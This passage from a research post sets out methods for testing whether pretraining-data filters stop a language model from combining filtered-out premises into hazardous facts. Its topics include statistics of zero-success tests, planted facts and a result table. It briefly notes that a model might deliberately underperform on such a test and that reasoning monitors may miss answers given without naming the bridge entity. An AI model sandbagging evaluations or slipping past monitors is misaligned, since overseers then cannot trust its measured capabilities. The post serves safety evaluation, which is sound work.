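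The filter's mistakes could supply more stand-ins. For example, O'Brien and colleagues' filter deleted a page about a basketball tournament. If a fact on such a page appears nowhere in the remaining training text, but its premises do, it can already serve as a stand-in. A developer who kept the deleted documents could use this method on a model it has already pretrained. Outsiders could try it too, since O'Brien and colleagues released their models and training text.

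Most studies of filtering use a whole subject as the stand-in, as Rathi and Radford do with medicine. That suits a test of a topic filter, but testing whether a model can combine facts requires removing single statements while leaving their premises in the training text.

The stand-ins should match the hazardous statements in whatever affects composition:

- how many documents state each premise
- how many facts the shortest route needs, and how many routes there are
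- what kind of thing the bridge entity is
- how often the training text uses the second fact in combination with others

The models that Yang and colleagues tested did far worse when the bridge entity was a year than when it was a country, so a test made up mostly of questions with years as the bridge would make almost any filter look effective. Testers should report results separately for each type of bridge entity.

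### Does the model know the premises?

The testers should first ask about each premise in its own conversation, so that the answer to one question doesn't end up in the prompt for another.

Wang and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with four answers and an "Unknown" option. They counted a fact as known only if the model chose correctly with enough confidence. Qwen3.5-27B's confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 14 percentage points on average, so they rescaled the model's probabilities, which reduced the difference to about 6 points.

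Open-ended questions are safer than multiple-choice ones where testers can use them, because the options can hint at the answer. On the original WMDP-Bio questions, always choosing the longest option scores 46%, well above chance. Testers should also ask about each premise in several wordings, since a model may recognise one phrasing and miss another.

A question can show whether the model fails to combine two premises only if the model knows both. Testers should drop the other questions but report how many they dropped. If the model knows both premises for only 60% of the stand-in questions, much of the filter's protection comes from the model not knowing the premises, and a later model may know more of them.

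### Asking for the conclusion

The testers then ask for the conclusion and require an immediate answer. The prompt can change the result a lot. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Claude Opus 4.5 added two recalled numbers correctly 64.7% of the time when the prompt contained the question once and no examples. Repeating the question five times raised this to 84.7%.

A test should therefore include repeated questions, filler and worked examples of other questions. The testers should pick the best prompt on one set of questions and measure its success on another, because a prompt may do well on the first set by luck. If the model has a looped design, it should run as many passes in the test as it will for users.

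Next, the testers ask the same questions and let the model reason in writing. They should record how often it answers correctly and how often it mentions the bridge entity, process P, in its reasoning. If the model often answers correctly without mentioning P, a monitor that looks for P will miss those answers.

In the last step, the testers should lightly train the model on two-hop questions about unrelated subjects and then ask about the stand-ins again. O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning their filtered models on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't improve the models' knowledge of the filtered subject, but a model that already knows both premises needs only practice at combining them.

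A single pass-or-fail result after this training gives little information about how much effort the improvement takes. Glarou and Jaggi used a better measure, the number of training tokens a filtered model needs to match an unfiltered one. For recombination, the testers could report how many practice questions the model needs before its success rate exceeds the developer's limit.

A model can score higher after training without having learned to combine facts. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with filtered pretraining data on deliberately false biology documents, hoping to make the unwanted knowledge harder to learn, but the models' scores on that subject often rose. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models better at exploiting patterns in the test. To detect this, testers should include questions that depend on a fact missing from the training text. If scores rise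 on those questions too, the model has probably become better at guessing.

### Comparisons that make a failure meaningful

The testers should give the same questions to a model with the same design and number of training tokens, but pretrained on unfiltered text that includes the conclusions. If neither model can answer, the questions may be badly worded or the facts too obscure. If the filtered model does just as well as the unfiltered one, the filter has failed, because the model has either combined the premises or learned the conclusion from a passage the filter missed.

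Pretraining a second large model is expensive, so most developers would have to make this comparison with smaller ones.

If the filtered model answers none of 300 questions correctly, it may be unable to combine the facts, or it may have misunderstood the instructions. To tell which, the test also needs questions in the same format that use facts the model is known to be able to combine. For a frontier model, these could be Greenblatt's two-hop questions, such as one asking for the motto of the 35th state to join the United States. Gemini 3 Pro got most of them right, so a score near zero would point to a fault in the test. A weaker model needs easier questions, perhaps ones where a country links the two facts.

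The testers can also put both facts in the prompt. Balesni and colleagues did this, mixing the relevant pair of facts among ten unrelated pairs. If the model answers correctly with the facts in the prompt but fails when it has to recall them, its difficulty is with using stored knowledge rather than with the question itself.

These control questions lose their value if the answers get into a later model's training text. Greenblatt removed one of his question sets from his public code for this reason. A developer should keep its questions private and write new ones for each model.

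### How many questions are enough?

If a model answers none of 300 independent questions correctly, the testers can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 1%. The reasoning is that a model with a true success rate p fails all 300 with probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If a model answers none of n questions correctly, the 95% upper limit on its accuracy is about 3 ÷ n. One of the margins in the previous section required accuracy below about 0.3%, and showing that would take about 1,000 questions with no correct answers. On a test of 300 questions, one correct answer raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

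The questions have to be independent, because asking one question 300 times would test only that question. Suppose the 300 questions share 30 bridge entities, ten questions to each, and the model gets all ten right or all ten wrong. The test then has only 30 independent results, and the limit is about 10%.

Guessing can also hide a small ability to combine facts. If a model can guess the right catalyst 5% of the time, it will get about 15 of the 300 right by luck, give or take 4. A model that also combines the facts in 2% of cases would get about 21, which is hard to distinguish from lucky guessing. To make lucky guesses rarer, the testers should choose questions with many plausible answers, as Greenblatt did.

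The limit also applies only to questions like the ones tested. Three hundred failures on questions about dyes and their catalysts are not reliable evidence of how the model would do on questions with a different kind of bridge entity.

### Seeing progress before accuracy moves

A model can get closer to combining two facts without producing any right answers. Suppose that when asked about K, a model gives the right catalyst, C, a probability of 0.1%. Its successor gives C 2% but gives a more common catalyst 10%, so it answers with the more common one. Both models score zero, although the second gives the right answer 20 times the probability.

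The successor may only have learned that such questions call for the name of a catalyst. To check, the testers can shuffle the right answers among the questions, as Balesni and colleagues did, and calculate

D = average log p(right answer) − average log p(shuffled answer)

If the model has only learned to name catalysts, the right and shuffled answers become more likely by about the same factor, and D stays near zero. If right answers typically have a probability of 2% and shuffled ones 0.5%, D is ln(0.02 ÷ 0.005) ≈ 1.4. The model then gives the right answer about four times the probability of another question's answer, even if it never ranks the right answer first.

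The testers should shuffle answers only among questions of the same type, since a model can easily rule out a city as the answer to a question about a catalyst. They can repeat the shuffle a thousand times and check how often a random pairing does as well as the true one. If hardly any do, luck is an unlikely explanation for the result.

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted passages about fictional things into the continued pretraining of open models. At each step, they tracked the probability the models gave to the correct endings of 1,800 test statements. Each time a model trained on a passage, the correct endings became more likely, even for statements that combined several of the passage's sentences. The rise was smaller for those statements than for paraphrases or exact copies. Training on a passage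 may also make its vocabulary more likely in general, which is another reason to compare with shuffled answers.

A D near zero is better evidence of inability than a score of zero, because it suggests the model hasn't formed even a weak link. A positive D is a warning, but it doesn't show when right answers will start to appear.

### Planting premises in the training text

Before pretraining, testers can invent facts and add the premises to the training text in separate documents, so they can be sure the conclusion does not appear there.

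Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) showed in *Train Once, Answer All* that planting facts in pretraining text is practical. They ran ten experiments at once while pretraining models of up to 2.7 billion parameters, with the main model trained on 210 billion tokens. The experiments changed 1.8% of the training text and barely affected the model's overall performance. The experiment that planted facts about fictional things used 26 million tokens, or about 0.01% of the text. None of the ten tested whether a model can combine facts planted in separate documents, but a developer could add that test to an ordinary training run.

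The testers could divide the invented facts into four groups:

| Planted in the training text | What correct answers would suggest |
|---|---|
| Both premises, in separate documents | The model combines them |
| Only the first premise | The model is guessing |
| Only the second premise | The model is guessing |
| Both premises and the conclusion | The model remembers the conclusion |

The model has combined facts if it does clearly better on the group with both premises than on the groups with only one. The group with the conclusion shows how well a model does when nothing is filtered, so the developer doesn't need to pretrain a second model for that comparison.

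The planted premises should appear about as often as comparable real ones. If the fact that process P needs catalyst C appears in three documents in the corpus, the testers should plant an invented counterpart in three documents, worded differently in each and spread through the training run. Chang and colleagues found that the gain from reading a passage fades as training continues, so a fact planted only near the end would have had less time to fade than most real ones.

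If the premises appear in the training data only as often as they naturally would, the model may not learn many of them. Bordt and Pawelczyk planted facts in the training data of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Every 1,000 steps, a program checked how well the model knew these facts and adjusted how often they appeared. At the end of training, the model still answered only 25% of questions about them correctly. If a model had an independent 25% chance of knowing each premise, it would know both premises in about 6% of pairs, so the testers would need 4,800 pairs to get 300 usable ones.

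They could therefore plant a second set much more often. The set at natural frequency would show how well the filter protects people now, and the more frequent set would show how much of that protection would remain if a later model learned the premises thoroughly.

Balesni and colleagues' models were much worse at combining two invented facts than at combining an invented fact with a real one, so a test that used only invented facts could make a filter look much safer than it is. A better test would invent a compound and add a statement to the corpus that a real process makes it. Documents in the corpus already state which catalyst the process needs. The bridge entity would then be a real process with all its usual connections, but no document could contain the conclusion that making the compound requires that catalyst. This is close to the case of compound K.

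A developer who has already pretrained its model could plant the premises during continued pretraining, as Chang and colleagues did. That takes less compute, but the model learns the invented premises later than the real ones, which may affect how well it combines them.

### A series of smaller models

A test of one model doesn't show whether the next one will pass. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* says that aggressive filtering of open-weight models may work for a time but won't hold up as models become more capable. To find out how quickly filtering fails as models grow, a developer could train several smaller models with the same filter, design and planted premises before pretraining the large one.

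Bordt and Pawelczyk trained models of four sizes, from 179 million to 2.7 billion parameters, making the same changes to the training text each time. To test recombination, the developer would plot D and the success rate against model size, predict the large model's result, and check the prediction.

Such a series needs many questions. Suppose the true success rates at three sizes are 0.5%, 1% and 2%. With 300 questions, the models would get about 1.5, 3 and 6 right, and chance could easily obscure the trend. With 3,000, they would get about 15, 30 and 60 right. The testers could also rely more on D, which uses information from every question, including the ones the model gets wrong.

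Larger models also learn more from the same text. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, training on a passage raised the probability of the right endings more in a 7-billion-parameter model than in a 1-billion-parameter one. If testers count questions whose premises the model can't recall, they may mistake better recall for a better ability to combine facts.

A flat line near zero, like the one Karmim and colleagues found, is harder to interpret than a rising one. Tests on small models may miss an ability that appears only with large-scale reasoning training, and results from a series of models with an ordinary design can't predict how a looped model will perform.

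### What each result permits

The table assumes the model knows both premises and passes the control questions. "Succeeds" means the model's success rate is above the limit the developer set before the test.

| Immediate answer | With written reasoning | What the developer may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | The filter protects statements of this kind under the tested conditions. |
| Fails | Succeeds | The filter protects them only when the model answers immediately. Otherwise, another safeguard has to check the reasoning or the answer. |
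| Succeeds | Succeeds | The filter doesn't protect them, and a monitor may find nothing in the reasoning. The developer has to remove premises or check answers. |
| Succeeds | Fails | The test probably has a fault, such as a shortcut or a confusing prompt. The developer should assume the filter fails until it finds the cause. |

Further training can change which row a model belongs in. If a model fails at first but succeeds after a few thousand practice questions, a company that doesn't offer fine-tuning may still use the first result, but a developer who plans to release the weights has to use the result after training.

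Failure in both conditions is the most favourable result, but it means little for models that weren't trained to reason in writing, such as those of O'Brien and colleagues. Judging by Greenblatt's results, Gemini 3 Pro would probably succeed in both conditions on many kinds of facts.

### When the test itself misleads

A model may answer correctly because the conclusion survived somewhere in the training text, and a search for the exact sentence won't rule this out. Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which a model completes texts it has never seen verbatim. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model completed 74.4% of them word for word. Testers therefore also need to search for paraphrases and other names. Rathi and Radford recall that early language models could produce some basic French although their training data seemingly contained none. They also note that unwanted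 text often turns up inside otherwise harmless documents.

A model may also fail because of how the testers taught it the facts. In Balesni and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini even when both could write out the steps. The researchers suspect that OpenAI's fine-tuning service taught the larger model new facts less well. A developer can avoid this problem by planting the facts in the pretraining data. The developer can also switch off written reasoning directly, whereas Greenblatt had to suppress Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning with an unusual prompt that may have lowered its scores.

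A model might also deliberately do worse on a test than it can, which would look the same as inability.

Even a well-run test measures only how often the model derives the stand-ins, and the hazardous statements aren't a random sample from the same set. Their premises may be better documented, or there may be more ways to derive them. The 1% limit for the stand-ins applies to the hazardous statements only if the developer can explain why those should be no easier to derive.

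The developer could check this by testing some of the hazardous statements themselves under tight security. It would have to do so before training the model to refuse, since a refusal doesn't show whether the model can produce the answer. But a secure test may cover only a few statements, and outsiders couldn't inspect the questions. If the model derived none of 20 statements, its success rate could still be as high as 14%.
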